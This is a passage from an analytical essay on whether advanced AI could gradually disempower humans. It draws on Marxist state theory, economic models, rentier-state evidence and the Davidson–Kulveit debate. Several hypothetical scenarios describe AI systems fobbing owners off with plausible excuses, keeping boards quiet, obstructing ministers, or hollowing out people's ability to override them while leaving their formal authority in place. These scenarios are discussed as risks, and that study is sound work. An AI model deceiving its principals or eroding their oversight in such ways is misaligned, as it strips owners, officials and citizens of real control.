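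The aristocracy's decline was also no loss to most people, who had never shared its power and eventually got the vote. One LessWrong commenter concluded that peaceful disempowerment by AI might be acceptable too, if we came to see AI systems as people with a claim on the future, as our children have. But the descendants of farm labourers gained from the aristocracy's decline because they took over some of its power. If AI systems take over from shareholders, those descendants also lose whatever influence they had. Anyone who calls that a fair exchange has to believe that AI systems can benefit from having power and that their benefit makes up for our loss.

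A bigger gap in the comparison is that the mill owners were human. Most of Millidge's reasons explain why the owners of one period lose out to the owners of the next, which has happened many times without humanity losing anything. For his argument to extend to AI, AI systems would have to accumulate wealth for themselves. He admits that companies have little direct economic incentive to build such systems, since a system that does what its owner wants is more useful to the owner. He expects them to appear through mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in the autonomy that businesses allow. A commenter thought he had conceded too much, because an employee who can pursue a goal for years is worth more than one who can't. That is a good reason to build AI with long-term goals, but a company would still want those goals to match its own.

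### Two pools of wealth

A simple calculation shows how much a difference in growth rates could matter. Suppose two investment funds start with £100 million each and pay nothing out. People approve every important decision in one, which grows by 15% a year. The other leaves everything to AI and grows by 20% a year.

| Year | Supervised fund | Unsupervised fund | Supervised share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
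| 0 | £100 million | £100 million | 50% |
| 10 | £405 million | £619 million | 40% |
| 20 | £1.6 billion | £3.8 billion | 30% |
| 30 | £6.6 billion | £23.7 billion | 22% |

After 30 years the cautious investors have 66 times as much money as they started with, but less than half their original share. If the economy's output has grown as fast as the funds, they can buy far more than before, but the other fund will outbid them for anything scarce.

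The growth rates are invented, and nobody knows whether requiring human approval would slow growth by 5 percentage points a year or by 0.05. Even if the rates were right, the table would show only that wealth moves from one fund to the other. Wealth passes from humans to AI only if the faster fund has no effective human owner. If a billionaire owns that fund and can withdraw the money whenever she wants, wealth has moved from cautious people to a less cautious one. If the fund's AI has learned to put her off with plausible excuses, she owns the money in name but the AI controls it in practice. If the law lets the fund own itself, it has no human owner even in name.

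We can test whether she still controls the fund by asking whether her order to sell everything and build hospitals would be carried out. She could pass this test without ever looking at how the fund invests, just as a pension saver today can cash in an index fund without knowing which companies are in it. She can also spend some of the fund's money without slowing its growth much. If her fund and an equally large rival both grow 20% a year, and she withdraws 1% of hers at the end of each year while the rival withdraws nothing, her share of their combined assets falls from 50% to about 43% over 30 years. Owners who only want a modest income face much less competitive pressure than the heavy pressure on owners who interfere in daily decisions.

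Opinions differ on how owners will fare. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the expectation that the economy may grow spectacularly while the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed, so that people who own shares beforehand stay rich forever. This would follow if every owner could join the faster fund and still get paid. The title of another essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, states a stronger view. The essay observes that talent is currently hard to buy with money, which suggests why owners might gain. A rich person who can't reliably identify a brilliant engineer today might instead rent an AI that does the engineer's job. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* takes the opposite position, that neither property nor shares in an AI company will save anyone, including billionaires and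 the heads of the AI companies.

A LessWrong commenter used Millidge's own example to explain the disagreement. Aristocrats would have kept their position if they had owned some percentage of the capital and the same percentage of industrialists and workers had been wholly devoted to making aristocrats richer. Owners would be in that situation if their AI systems reliably did what they wanted and were as productive as any others. The researcher Tom Davidson starts from the same possibility when he objects that a small group of people would stay in control.

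Small investors could lose their say even if the largest owners kept theirs. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests that once everybody can use AI to analyse public information, the advantage goes to those with enough capital to act on the analysis. Investors might then earn most by pooling their money and letting a few agents, "human or AI", make the decisions. If the agents were human, this would concentrate power among people rather than transfer it to AI. The argument applies equally to both kinds of agent, so it doesn't show which kind investors will end up with.

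### Companies that trade with one another

An owner's last protection might be that companies need human customers. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) tell a story in which companies no longer need them. Critch published an earlier version of the story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

The story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and it soon replaces some chief executives too. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job. Most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, and life improves in almost every country. A few companies insist on keeping human workers and go out of business because they can't match their competitors' prices.

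Companies in mining and materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with each other. Together they produce everything they need, including new factories and robots. Critch and Russell call this a "production web". The companies pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. Auditors can't follow what the companies do, and the companies' own boards can't tell whether they are serving people or only keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run short.

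In Marx's example, a mill with old machines lost business because its cloth cost more. In the production web, a company can also lose business because it is slow, since fast companies prefer to deal with other fast companies. A supplier whose board meets on Thursdays might offer the best price and still lose the contract because the buyer's software closed a deal on Monday morning. Each company that automates its negotiations gives its trading partners another reason to automate theirs.

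Trading algorithms have already acted too fast for people to supervise each trade, though on a small scale. In the "flash crash" of 2010, algorithms from many companies together knocked more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, so they kept control of the market as a whole. Critch and Russell warn that this might not always be possible with more powerful AI.

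The story is less convincing about what happens to the owners' money. A steel company and a robot company can trade with each other and still pay dividends, which the shareholders can spend on food. For production to stop serving human needs completely, the companies have to stop paying their owners, or the owners have to lose the power to make them pay. Trade between companies doesn't cause either. In the story, this happens because the software learned the wrong objectives, which is a failure of AI alignment in the sense that the AI doesn't do what the board wants.

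Competition could still contribute to the failure. A board might review its AI chief executive's plans every week, notice that rivals review theirs once a year, and decide it must do the same. The directors would know that more decisions would go against their wishes, and might privately hope that all the other boards would slow down too. After many years of such concessions, a company could move far from what its owners wanted. Owners could plausibly lose control this way, but only if the AI's errors accumulate in a harmful direction and nobody corrects them at the annual review.

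### Automation that removes the customers

Owners might also suffer in the opposite case, where companies still need human customers but automation makes those customers poor. Saint-Paul (2025) models this case mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, an IZA Institute of Labor Economics discussion paper. He calls the owners "oligarchs" because he assumes they control government policy.

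People in the model buy one of each good, in a fixed order from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Anyone can make any good by an old method. Each good also has a modern method that is cheaper per unit but requires a fixed amount of skilled work, such as management, however many units the company sells. For each good, one oligarch owns the modern method and charges a price just low enough to keep out producers using the old one. AI then does all the skilled work. Skilled workers lose their higher pay, and all workers earn the same basic wage. Saint-Paul ignores the oligarchs' purchases when working out which goods have a mass market, because there are so few oligarchs.

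These figures are made up to fit his equations. Of 100 workers, half are unskilled and earn £100, and half are skilled and earn £160. Each unit of a good sells for £1 and costs 50p to make by the modern method, and each kind of good also requires £18.75 of skilled work. All 100 workers buy goods 1 to 100, but only the skilled can afford goods 101 to 160. When AI arrives, nobody can afford those extra 60 goods unless the government taxes profits and shares the money out.

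| Profit after tax | Before AI | AI, no tax | AI, profits taxed at one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of goods 1–100 | £31.25 | £50 | £33.33 |
| Each of goods 101–120 | £6.25 | nothing | £33.33 |
| Each of goods 121–160 | £6.25 | nothing | nothing |
| All owners together | £3,500 | £5,000 | £4,000 |

Each company would like to save £18.75 by using AI, but when they all do, the makers of the sixty higher goods lose their whole market. The makers of necessities keep every customer and pay less to serve them. Saint-Paul proves that, without redistribution, owners as a group always earn more with AI, even though the "collapse of consumer society" in the paper's title ruins some of them.

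The outcome depends on how owners influence policy. If the maker of good 120 could decide alone, she would choose the one-third tax, because it gives each worker another £20 and brings back her customers. If owners compete by paying politicians, the makers of necessities can outbid her, and there is no redistribution. But owners may prefer to keep AI out if they expect popular pressure to force a high tax on them after it arrives, which in these figures means a tax of about 46%. Saint-Paul also finds that owners may block AI if they value staying in business for its own sake.

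*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses a different model, in which several identical companies sell to the same workers, and reaches a bleaker result for owners. Suppose there are ten companies, and replacing one employee saves £30,000 but removes £40,000 of spending from the market. The company that does this loses only a tenth of that spending, £4,000, so it gains £26,000. If all ten companies do it, each saves £30,000 but loses £40,000 in sales. They are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the pottery owners. The paper tests six remedies and finds that only a tax on automation fully solves the problem. The tax must equal the harm each company does to the others' sales, which in this example is £36,000 for each job.

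The two models differ on total profits largely because of who still has money to spend. In Saint-Paul's model, people still do the unskilled work, so the market for necessities survives. In the other model, AI can replace a company's entire workforce. Neither model describes a loss of control to AI. Saint-Paul's oligarchs set the policy throughout, and the companies in the other model still choose how many people to dismiss, although competition leaves them few good options.

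The collapse of the mass market also fits badly with the production web. Owners lose money when workers become poor only if their companies depend on workers' spending. If companies can prosper by selling steel and robots to each other, owners who can still collect their dividends have little to fear from poor customers. An economy could have some of both problems, with supermarkets failing while steelmakers boom, but the more companies can rely on each other's orders, the less losing human customers can hurt their owners.

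## How officials could lose control of the state

Owners who could no longer steer their companies might ask the government for help, as the Staffordshire pottery owners did. The government could help only if ministers and officials controlled the state, and Marxists have long doubted that they do when profits are at stake. Marx and Engels called the executive of the modern state a committee for managing the common affairs of the bourgeoisie, but capitalists rarely sit on it. Anyone who thinks that states serve capital therefore has to explain why governments full of lawyers, teachers and former trade unionists have mostly protected private property too.

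Ralph Miliband, a political theorist working in Britain, thought the state served capitalists largely because of who its officials were. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969) he documented that many senior civil servants, judges and generals came from well-off families and shared schools, clubs and opinions with business leaders. Nicos Poulantzas replied in *The Problem of the Capitalist State* (1969), a review of Miliband's book, that such ties were an effect of capitalist rule, not its cause. He applied Marx's term "bearer" to officials. On this view, a minister whose father was a docker will end up protecting the same class relations as one whose father was a banker, because both face the same companies, laws and budgets. Cosmonaut's *Why the “Ruling Class” Need Not Rule* (2023) takes from Poulantzas the lesson that workers cannot simply take over the existing state and use it for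 their own ends.

The classic example is Louis Bonaparte, who in 1851 overthrew a French parliament in which the bourgeoisie had its own representatives. By Marx's account, most of that class welcomed him because a strong government would leave them free to make money. According to Viewpoint Magazine's *Bernstein in Seattle* (2016), Poulantzas thought Marx saw this as a feature of every capitalist state. Miliband, in *The Capitalist State*, objected to what he called "structural super-determinism", because if the structure settles everything, it should make no difference whether liberals or fascists govern. Miliband, who had fled Belgium as a Jewish teenager when the Nazis invaded, thought it made a great deal of difference.

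His objection, like the factory inspectors' reports on mill owners, suggests that a role can pressure a person without determining every decision he makes. But this doesn't establish how strong the pressure is or where it comes from.

### What happens when investors lose confidence

The American sociologist Fred Block complained that earlier theories had treated structures in an "abstract and mystifying way". His 1977 essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, which Jacobin reprinted in 2020, describes what happens to officials who defy capital. Block thinks capitalists know what is good for their own firms but rarely know what capitalism needs to survive. Officials have to think more about what the system needs, because they could lose power if the economy or public order broke down. Lobbying, campaign donations and the appointment of bankers to ministries also help business, but he considers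 them secondary.

Officials need a reasonably busy economy because a slump cuts tax revenue, makes borrowing harder, and creates unemployment, which voters blame on the government. Private investors largely determine how busy the economy is. Block uses "business confidence" to mean their combined judgement of whether a country is a good place to put money. When that confidence falls, investment falls too, even if each investor is only looking after his own savings.

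Suppose a left-wing party wins an election by promising higher wages and better public services. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. If the government goes ahead anyway, firms raise prices to protect their profits, exports fall and money leaves the country. The government can then drop its programme or impose controls on prices, imports and transfers abroad. Controls frighten business owners, who stop investing, so unemployment rises while shops run short of goods. Eventually the government loses its majority, or the army removes it.

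Block based this sequence on several twentieth-century cases, including Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile, which the army overthrew in 1973. He argues that ordinary investment decisions are enough to paralyse such governments, with no need for a conspiracy. The Chilean case cannot be used to show this, because the United States was secretly working against Allende at the same time.

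A better test came in France after Block wrote the essay. François Mitterrand's Socialist government, elected in 1981, increased spending while most other large economies were in recession. Inflation rose, the balance of payments worsened, and currency traders forced a series of devaluations. The government then reversed many of its policies and turned to austerity. Investors had defeated its plan for faster growth, but it still controlled some decisions. It kept retirement at 60 and a fifth week of paid holiday, and Mitterrand remained president until 1995.

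Block also says that investors have less power over governments in major wars and depressions. A government at war controls the movement of money and keeps factories busy with its own orders. In a depression, investors have already cut back so far that threatening further cuts has little effect. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt could appoint his neighbour Henry Morgenthau to a senior economic post instead of a financier who would reassure the markets, and could take the United States off the gold standard. In normal times this would have driven capital abroad, but few other countries were safer. Block thinks pressure from workers, together with officials' wish to expand their own powers, then produced the New Deal reforms.

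### Taxing owners without losing their investment

Officials who must keep investors happy might seem unable to redistribute much income. The political scientists Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) tested this idea with a mathematical model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. In the model, owners of capital decide how much profit to spend on themselves and how much to invest, while a government chooses taxes and transfers. They used it to examine how far the government can move consumption from owners to wage earners before investment falls.

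In a hypothetical economy that produces £100 billion a year, wage earners receive £60 billion and consume all of it. Owners receive £40 billion in profit, invest £20 billion and spend the other £20 billion on themselves. The government now takes three-quarters of what owners withdraw for their own use and gives it to wage earners. If owners still invest £20 billion, they consume £5 billion and wage earners consume £75 billion.

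Whether owners keep investing depends on what they gain by waiting. The figures below are for an owner with £100 of profit who can spend it now or invest it at 10% and spend the proceeds in a year. For simplicity, the tax rate is 50%.

| | Can spend now | Can spend in a year | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | £100 | £110 | 10% |
| Tax on all profit | £50 | £52.50 | 5% |
| Tax only on profit withdrawn for spending | £50 | £55 | 10% |
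| The same tax, starting next year | £100 | £55 | loss of 45% |

A 50% tax on all profit halves the reward for investing. A tax only on withdrawals makes owners poorer but leaves that reward unchanged. If the tax rate is t and the annual return is r, a pound buys 1 − t if withdrawn now, or (1 − t)(1 + r) if invested and withdrawn in a year. Waiting therefore multiplies what owners can buy by 1 + r at any tax rate below 100%. They have no reason to invest less, as long as they respond to the tax by cutting their spending by the same proportion every year. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that, with the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between the two groups is compatible with continued private investment.

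According to Marx, competition leaves owners free to spend part of their profit, and such a tax falls on that part. An owner who was purely a personification of capital would reinvest all the profit and pay none of this tax.

The last row of the table shows Przeworski and Wallerstein's warning that owners who expect a tax have a reason to take their money out before it starts. With a return of 10%, an expected tax of just over 9% makes spending now better than waiting a year. Investment therefore falls between the announcement and the start of the tax, even though the tax would do no harm once in force. A party that campaigns on such a tax for a year and then takes another year to get it through parliament may cause a slump before it collects anything.

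This result changes little when owners can move their money abroad. In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) found that free movement of capital puts extra limits on taxation only when investors expect taxes to rise. They therefore doubted that this freedom explained the fall in tax rates on capital over the previous fifteen years.

*A Theory of Political Transitions* argues that the expectation of radical reform may also make a military coup more likely, as in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. But in the long run, the paper argues, redistributing assets may make democracy more secure, because greater equality leaves less to fight over in later tax disputes.

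The claim that officials have no choice is too strong. They can choose among very different distributions of income, though they may lose office during the transition from one to another. A government with a secure majority can shorten the transition by applying a tax from the day it announces it, though owners may have anticipated the tax. The model does not answer all of Block's case, because it concerns taxes and transfers and does not show that investors would tolerate price controls or the nationalisation of their firms. A real tax office would also have to stop owners from recording personal purchases, such as yachts, as business equipment.

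### What ties a state to its citizens

Officials have needed ordinary citizens as well as investors. *Gradual Disempowerment* begins its discussion of states with their dependence on citizens, who pay taxes, serve in the army and the police, and staff the administration. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers had to become more responsive because they relied on their subjects for money and soldiers. *The Origins of State Capacity* describes Tilly's related argument that centuries of war gave governments a reason to build effective tax systems.

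The state's dependence on its citizens gave them bargaining power, but they did not always gain much from it. The Soviet Union educated its whole population and conscripted millions of men, yet it held no free national election until 1989. Kulveit and colleagues instead cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the countries became democracies about two generations later. A state that needs skilled workers has to teach them to read, but many other factors affect whether it also gives them the vote.

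AI could loosen each of these ties. The first is money. Individual income and payroll taxes provide about four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from people's work. If AI did the work, the money would have to come from the companies that owned or ran the AI, and a government would lose less revenue when citizens were ill, badly educated or on strike.

Soldiers and police can restrain a government by turning against it or by refusing particular orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd. If a government treats them or their families badly, they may stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow it. Autonomous weapons have no families, so they would lack one of the reasons soldiers have to rebel or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could identify and stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter, which would take away the public's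 last resort.

Administrators and judges matter because no law covers every case. A benefits clerk, for example, can accept a late form if the applicant has a good excuse. AI could make such decisions more consistently and at any hour, and could also draft laws and interpret them in court. Citizens might then need their own AI system to find out what the rules were. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to bring some benefits, including less crime and less petty corruption.

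They argue that governments would accept the loss of human involvement partly because of rivalry with other states. A country that relies on people for defence, economic planning or regulation may fall behind one that gives more power to AI. They cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who wrote of competing states that "what is effective becomes mandatory". This is close to Marx's argument about mills, but states can survive inefficiency for longer. A mill that loses money on every article may close within a year, whereas very few countries have disappeared through conquest since 1945. A country at war, or one that expects an attack, has much less time.

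AI administrators could also be cheaper than human ones, and rulers may prefer staff who do not take bribes, build up their own followings or refuse orders on principle. This desire for control would exist even in a country with no rivals.

Block, like Kulveit and colleagues, thinks that governments serve the people they depend on. His argument suggests that if AI ends a government's dependence on workers and soldiers, the government will still depend on whoever provides its revenue. A finance minister whose budget came mostly from five AI companies would have less to fear from voters, but a great deal to fear if one of the five decided to build its next data centre abroad. Przeworski and Wallerstein's tax on withdrawn profits would not necessarily help her, because it would raise no money if the companies reinvested all their profits, as the companies in a production web might.

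### Oil revenue and democracy

Kulveit and colleagues' main historical comparison is with rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how it spends them. It can also buy the loyalty of the army and powerful families. Economists add that such a government has less incentive to build a good tax system, so it may remain dependent on oil.

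The evidence that oil weakens democracy is mixed, and the disagreement is directly relevant to AI. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, and some were autocracies before they found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods. It found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic, and might even have made them more so.

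Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the answer depends on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then captured far more of it, often by nationalising the industry. Andersen and Ross found that from about 1980, oil wealth did make it harder for dictatorships to become democracies.

If they are right, who gets the money from a valuable resource matters more than which country it is in. A government that owned the AI systems doing most of the country's work would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. One that collected modest taxes from foreign AI companies would be more like an oil state of the 1950s, and its officials might be weak rather than dictatorial.

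The findings also give more reason to worry about existing dictatorships than about democracies. Oil seems better at keeping autocrats in power than at turning democracies into autocracies. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so we can't infer from Norway what would happen to a democracy that needed none of these things from its citizens.

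### More powerful officials and displaced officials

A ruler with oil revenue still controls the state, and he has more freedom than one who must ask his subjects for taxes. The rentier comparison therefore supports the claim that officials could escape the influence of citizens, but not the claim that officials would lose power themselves. The same is true of surveillance that prevents protests and of weapons that never refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI systems do not challenge authority "if successfully controlled". A president who did control them would be more powerful than before, so the danger on this evidence is dictatorship.

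Yet in the milder outcome they describe, high-level decisions still end up disconnected from "citizens and even politicians". They give different reasons for the politicians. Ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Oversight boards might need more AI to understand the decisions they review. In the more extreme version, the systems would start to bypass human decisions as a source of error or delay. These are forecasts, and the oil states provide no precedent for them.

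Ministers who depend on human experts are a closer precedent. Max Weber, the German sociologist, observed a century ago that a politician facing trained officials is an amateur among specialists. Ministers have long signed laws they could not have drafted. They have kept some effective control because they can dismiss an adviser, consult another or notice that a policy has failed. AI could make some of this easier. A minister could put the same question to systems from three companies in an afternoon. That would help unless all three made the same mistake or she couldn't tell which was right.

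Suppose a health minister's AI system recommends closing a hospital. She refuses and the hospital stays open, so she has effective control over that decision. But the system may also make 10,000 smaller decisions a week about staff, drugs and waiting lists, and she sees only twenty of them. If those decisions follow the policy she chose, she is still in charge, much as the owner of an index fund is. If they leave the hospital with fewer and fewer doctors until she has to close it, her refusal only delayed the closure. Critics and defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument disagree about whether heads of government would end up like constitutional kings, and the answer depends largely on which of these cases is more typical.

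Rivalry between states is the best reason to expect officials to hand AI decisions they could have kept. A general who checks every target may lose to one who lets AI choose. But a government could let AI choose targets in seconds and still keep the decision to go to war, which leaders usually have days or months to consider. The argument is strongest where speed decides the outcome and much weaker for pensions or school curricula, where a country loses little by taking another month to decide.

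Officials could also gain power first and lose it later. A ruler who replaces troublesome soldiers and civil servants with obedient AI is safer from coups and strikes. But if the systems stop doing what he wants, he will need people who can run the ministries and the army without them. He could keep a reserve of trained staff, as countries keep military reservists, but he would be paying for skills he hoped never to use and rebuilding the group that could once refuse his orders.

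## The objection that a small group would stay in control

A ruler with obedient AI is stronger because he has less need of the people who once restrained him. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, thinks much of the gradual disempowerment argument leads to this result. In rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he says the versions he finds convincing either depend on misaligned AI, which does not do what its owners or users want, or end in power concentration, where a few people gain control while most lose it.

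Davidson agrees that states may stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need, and that people could lose power without any AI trying to seize it. He also thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved alignment. But he guesses, without calculating the figure, that such scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

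Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Even if AI reliably serves its user and developer, he expects people to voluntarily hand it more and more power until AI systems control the future. He doubts that humans would survive this for long.

### Who would receive the income from AI

Kulveit and colleagues infer that people will lose influence over the economy once they no longer earn wages. Davidson objects that if neither people nor AI systems earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, also think that capital's share of income may rise greatly, even if many well-paid jobs survive, and that this would make society much more unequal.

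Davidson's argument also covers AI systems that earn wages. Suppose the law lets an AI system keep its earnings, and a system that costs £1 an hour to run can charge £10. Anyone with a spare computer can start another copy and charge £9, and the price falls until it is close to £1. The AI has almost nothing left to save, and the £1 goes to whoever owns the computers and the power station. If AI wages stayed high, Davidson thinks governments could easily tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

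Kulveit replied to Davidson's notes that all this relies on the state. Owners keep their shares only while courts and police enforce their claims, and a tax on AI helps only the people whom the state decides to pay. He also repeated Millidge's point that owners may fail to buy into the right industries during rapid change. He added that an institution can collect money in someone's name without giving them any say over it. His example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a good deal of say over the duties and could spend the proceeds, but the present king has neither power.

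Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state, so he didn't see why the state would matter more once income came from capital. Another commenter suggested that it would matter more because everyone in an automated economy is in the position of a pensioner. Someone who loses her savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This shows that owners would have more to lose, but not that anyone is more likely to take it from them.

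The same commenter pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. But the rules shut out most AI systems too. Davidson took this as further evidence for power concentration, since the gains would go to the humans legally allowed to invest.

Kulveit complained in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026) that economists let the numbers change after advanced AI arrives but assume that the structure of society stays much the same. Davidson's argument does assume that shares, taxes and courts survive. *On owning galaxies* criticises people who expect to exchange AI shares for entire galaxies, and blames their confidence in property rights on a lack of imagination. Both criticisms are reasons to be less sure that today's owners will keep their wealth, but they don't show that AI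 systems would get it, because a dictator could take it instead.

### What owners would want

Wealth gives people control only if they can use it for their own purposes. Davidson accepts that AI may produce most of what we read and watch, but he thinks human customers will still decide what succeeds, because they will have nearly all the money. He expects that people who get hooked on harmful products will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy the people who are flourishing.

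Kulveit replied that economists usually take people's wants as given, but culture largely creates them. He mentioned people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts in right-wing American Twitter debates and earn little apart from what they get for their posts. In his view, they can influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence, and that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. Ownership may not help much, though, because a company that sells addictive videos earns more by making them more addictive, and its shareholders may watch them too.

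One reader compared AI writers with Voltaire, whom the court of Louis XVI read although he was hostile to it. The reader guessed that the court would have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered aristocrats, but few people were as witty as Voltaire. AI could supply any number of witty flatterers. Even if pro-human groups paid for only 1% of what AI wrote, their share might be about as engaging as the rest. If so, AI is less likely than Voltaire was to talk elites out of their power. But a court with that many flatterers would also have heard fewer unwelcome truths, and Davidson's argument depends on leaders hearing them.

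### Honest advice and repeated bargaining

The United States, China and a few companies lead in AI, and Davidson thinks dozens of people control them. If developers have solved alignment, each of these people can ask a truthful AI whether the present course ends in ruin. He finds it hard to picture how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would all lose power after hearing the answer. They have every reason to agree to stop, and there aren't many of them to persuade. AI could help them negotiate, and governments could make companies comply.

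Knowing about a ruinous race doesn't always stop it, as the pottery owners found. Davidson answers that leaders would face the same choice repeatedly, which can make cooperation stable. Suppose two leaders each gain 10 a year if both hold back, and 4 if both race. If only one races, he gains 15 and the other gains 2. In a single year, a leader gains more by racing whatever his rival does. But if the rivalry continues, a leader who breaks the deal gains 5 more in the first year and 6 less in each later year, because his rival starts racing too.

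Now suppose the rivalry has an 80% chance each year of lasting another year. A leader who keeps the deal can expect a total of 50. One who cheats can expect 31 if his rival finds out after one year, about 47 after three years, and 52 after four, at which point cheating leaves him better off. The deal therefore depends on how quickly each side can detect a breach.

Repeated bargaining also works only if no single year is decisive. If a short lead let one leader dominate the other permanently, nobody could punish him afterwards. Repeated bargaining is therefore a better remedy for companies that compete for customers than for states that fear a decisive weapon.

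Davidson imagines a worst case in which leaders wait in a bunker while their AI systems fight an intense economic or military contest, then come out and take over whatever the systems have won. Like an investor who never supervises her fund but can still cash it in, they would lose no speed to their rivals because they wouldn't be supervising their systems. The plan depends on the AI handing over the winnings, and it does much less for people who have no bunker.

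Davidson adds that a gradual danger leaves more time to respond than a coup or a sudden AI takeover, so he would put off most of the work on it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason not to wait. Each decision that bypasses people weakens an institution's ability to make the next one. People keep their votes and formal authority but eventually lose the expertise and standing to challenge AI's decisions. After ten years of such decisions, a finance minister might read an accurate warning and find that nobody left in the department can run it without AI.

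Jedlička expects people to react much earlier, possibly before the AI they fear exists. Just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough depositors believe it, the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause social upheaval. He calls this a "social singularity". Such a reaction would make a quiet, gradual loss of power less likely, but alarmed leaders might start a conflict instead of signing a treaty.

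### Whether the person in charge gives the orders

Kulveit also disputed the premise that dozens of people control large states and companies. He wrote under Davidson's notes that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve its interests too, even when those differ from what its leader wants.

He saw two possibilities for the American government. If its AI systems served the state as a whole, officials would end up rubber-stamping decisions. If they served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and he expected both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asked why officials would let anyone build systems that served the state but bypassed them, and why they wouldn't change the systems' goals when they foresaw trouble. He added that the state's formal goals include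 protecting its people.

Suppose a finance ministry tells its AI system to protect the country's tax revenue, and the minister then wants a tax cut before an election. The system finds sound legal reasons to delay the cut, as a cautious civil servant might. It is following the ministry's instructions while obstructing the minister. She has lost very little if she can rewrite those instructions that afternoon, but she is in the situation Kulveit describes if changing them requires the approval of six committees that all rely on the same system.

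Kulveit and Davidson therefore mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit counts a system as aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks people could gradually lose power to such systems without that power ending up with a few humans. Davidson is much less worried about AI that handles such conflicts as well as a fairly competent person would.

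Davidson even thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent. He compares letting humans make big decisions in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a reason for caution, even with a single AI that has no competitors and whose goal, people's welfare, is correctly specified. People's power to override the AI is an obstacle to it whatever its goal, so its best strategy may be to leave their formal authority in place while weakening their ability to use it. The paper compares this with Alexis de Tocqueville's fear of a mild government that keeps its subjects in "perpetual childhood".

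This doesn't refute Davidson's claim about leaders, because an AI that seeks people's welfare differs from one that obeys its owner, including when she tells it to stop. But it counts against handing control to a system on the grounds that its intentions are good.

### How British kings lost their power

Kulveit's example of formal power without real power was the United Kingdom, where officials do many things in the king's name that he doesn't decide. A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. His son Charles II got the throne back on stricter terms, and opponents overthrew James II when he tried to rule against Parliament. Later kings had seen what happened to Charles I, and to Louis XVI in France, so they gave up the rest of their power. On this account, the right comparison is with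 AI systems violently taking over some countries and other countries then surrendering, which is closer to the usual story of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

The historian Wim Blockmans supports the violent part of this history in *Limitations to Monarchical Power* (2004), where he writes that England probably had the worst record in western Europe for violent attacks on kings and those around them, at least until the seventeenth century. He also says that no such attacks happened in the old German Empire. Its emperors were still hardly absolute rulers, since leading princes elected them, so monarchs can be weak without such violence.

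Another reader thought the comparison rested on a false premise, because medieval kings never had the power they claimed. They depended on wealthy lords, who put up with a king partly because his court settled their disputes, and who could remove him if he became too unpopular. When kings later gained something close to absolute power, the old justification for having them disappeared.

The later history of the monarchy fits Kulveit's argument better. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse assent to a bill, in 1708. The power has since lapsed through disuse, though no one abolished it, which shows that a ruler can keep a formal power for centuries after losing the real one. But Parliament had won its position by force before this happened, and human ministers took over the powers the monarch lost. For AI to repeat this history, AI systems would need their own source of strength, as Parliament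 had armies and control of taxation.

### Davidson's best case for the view he doubts

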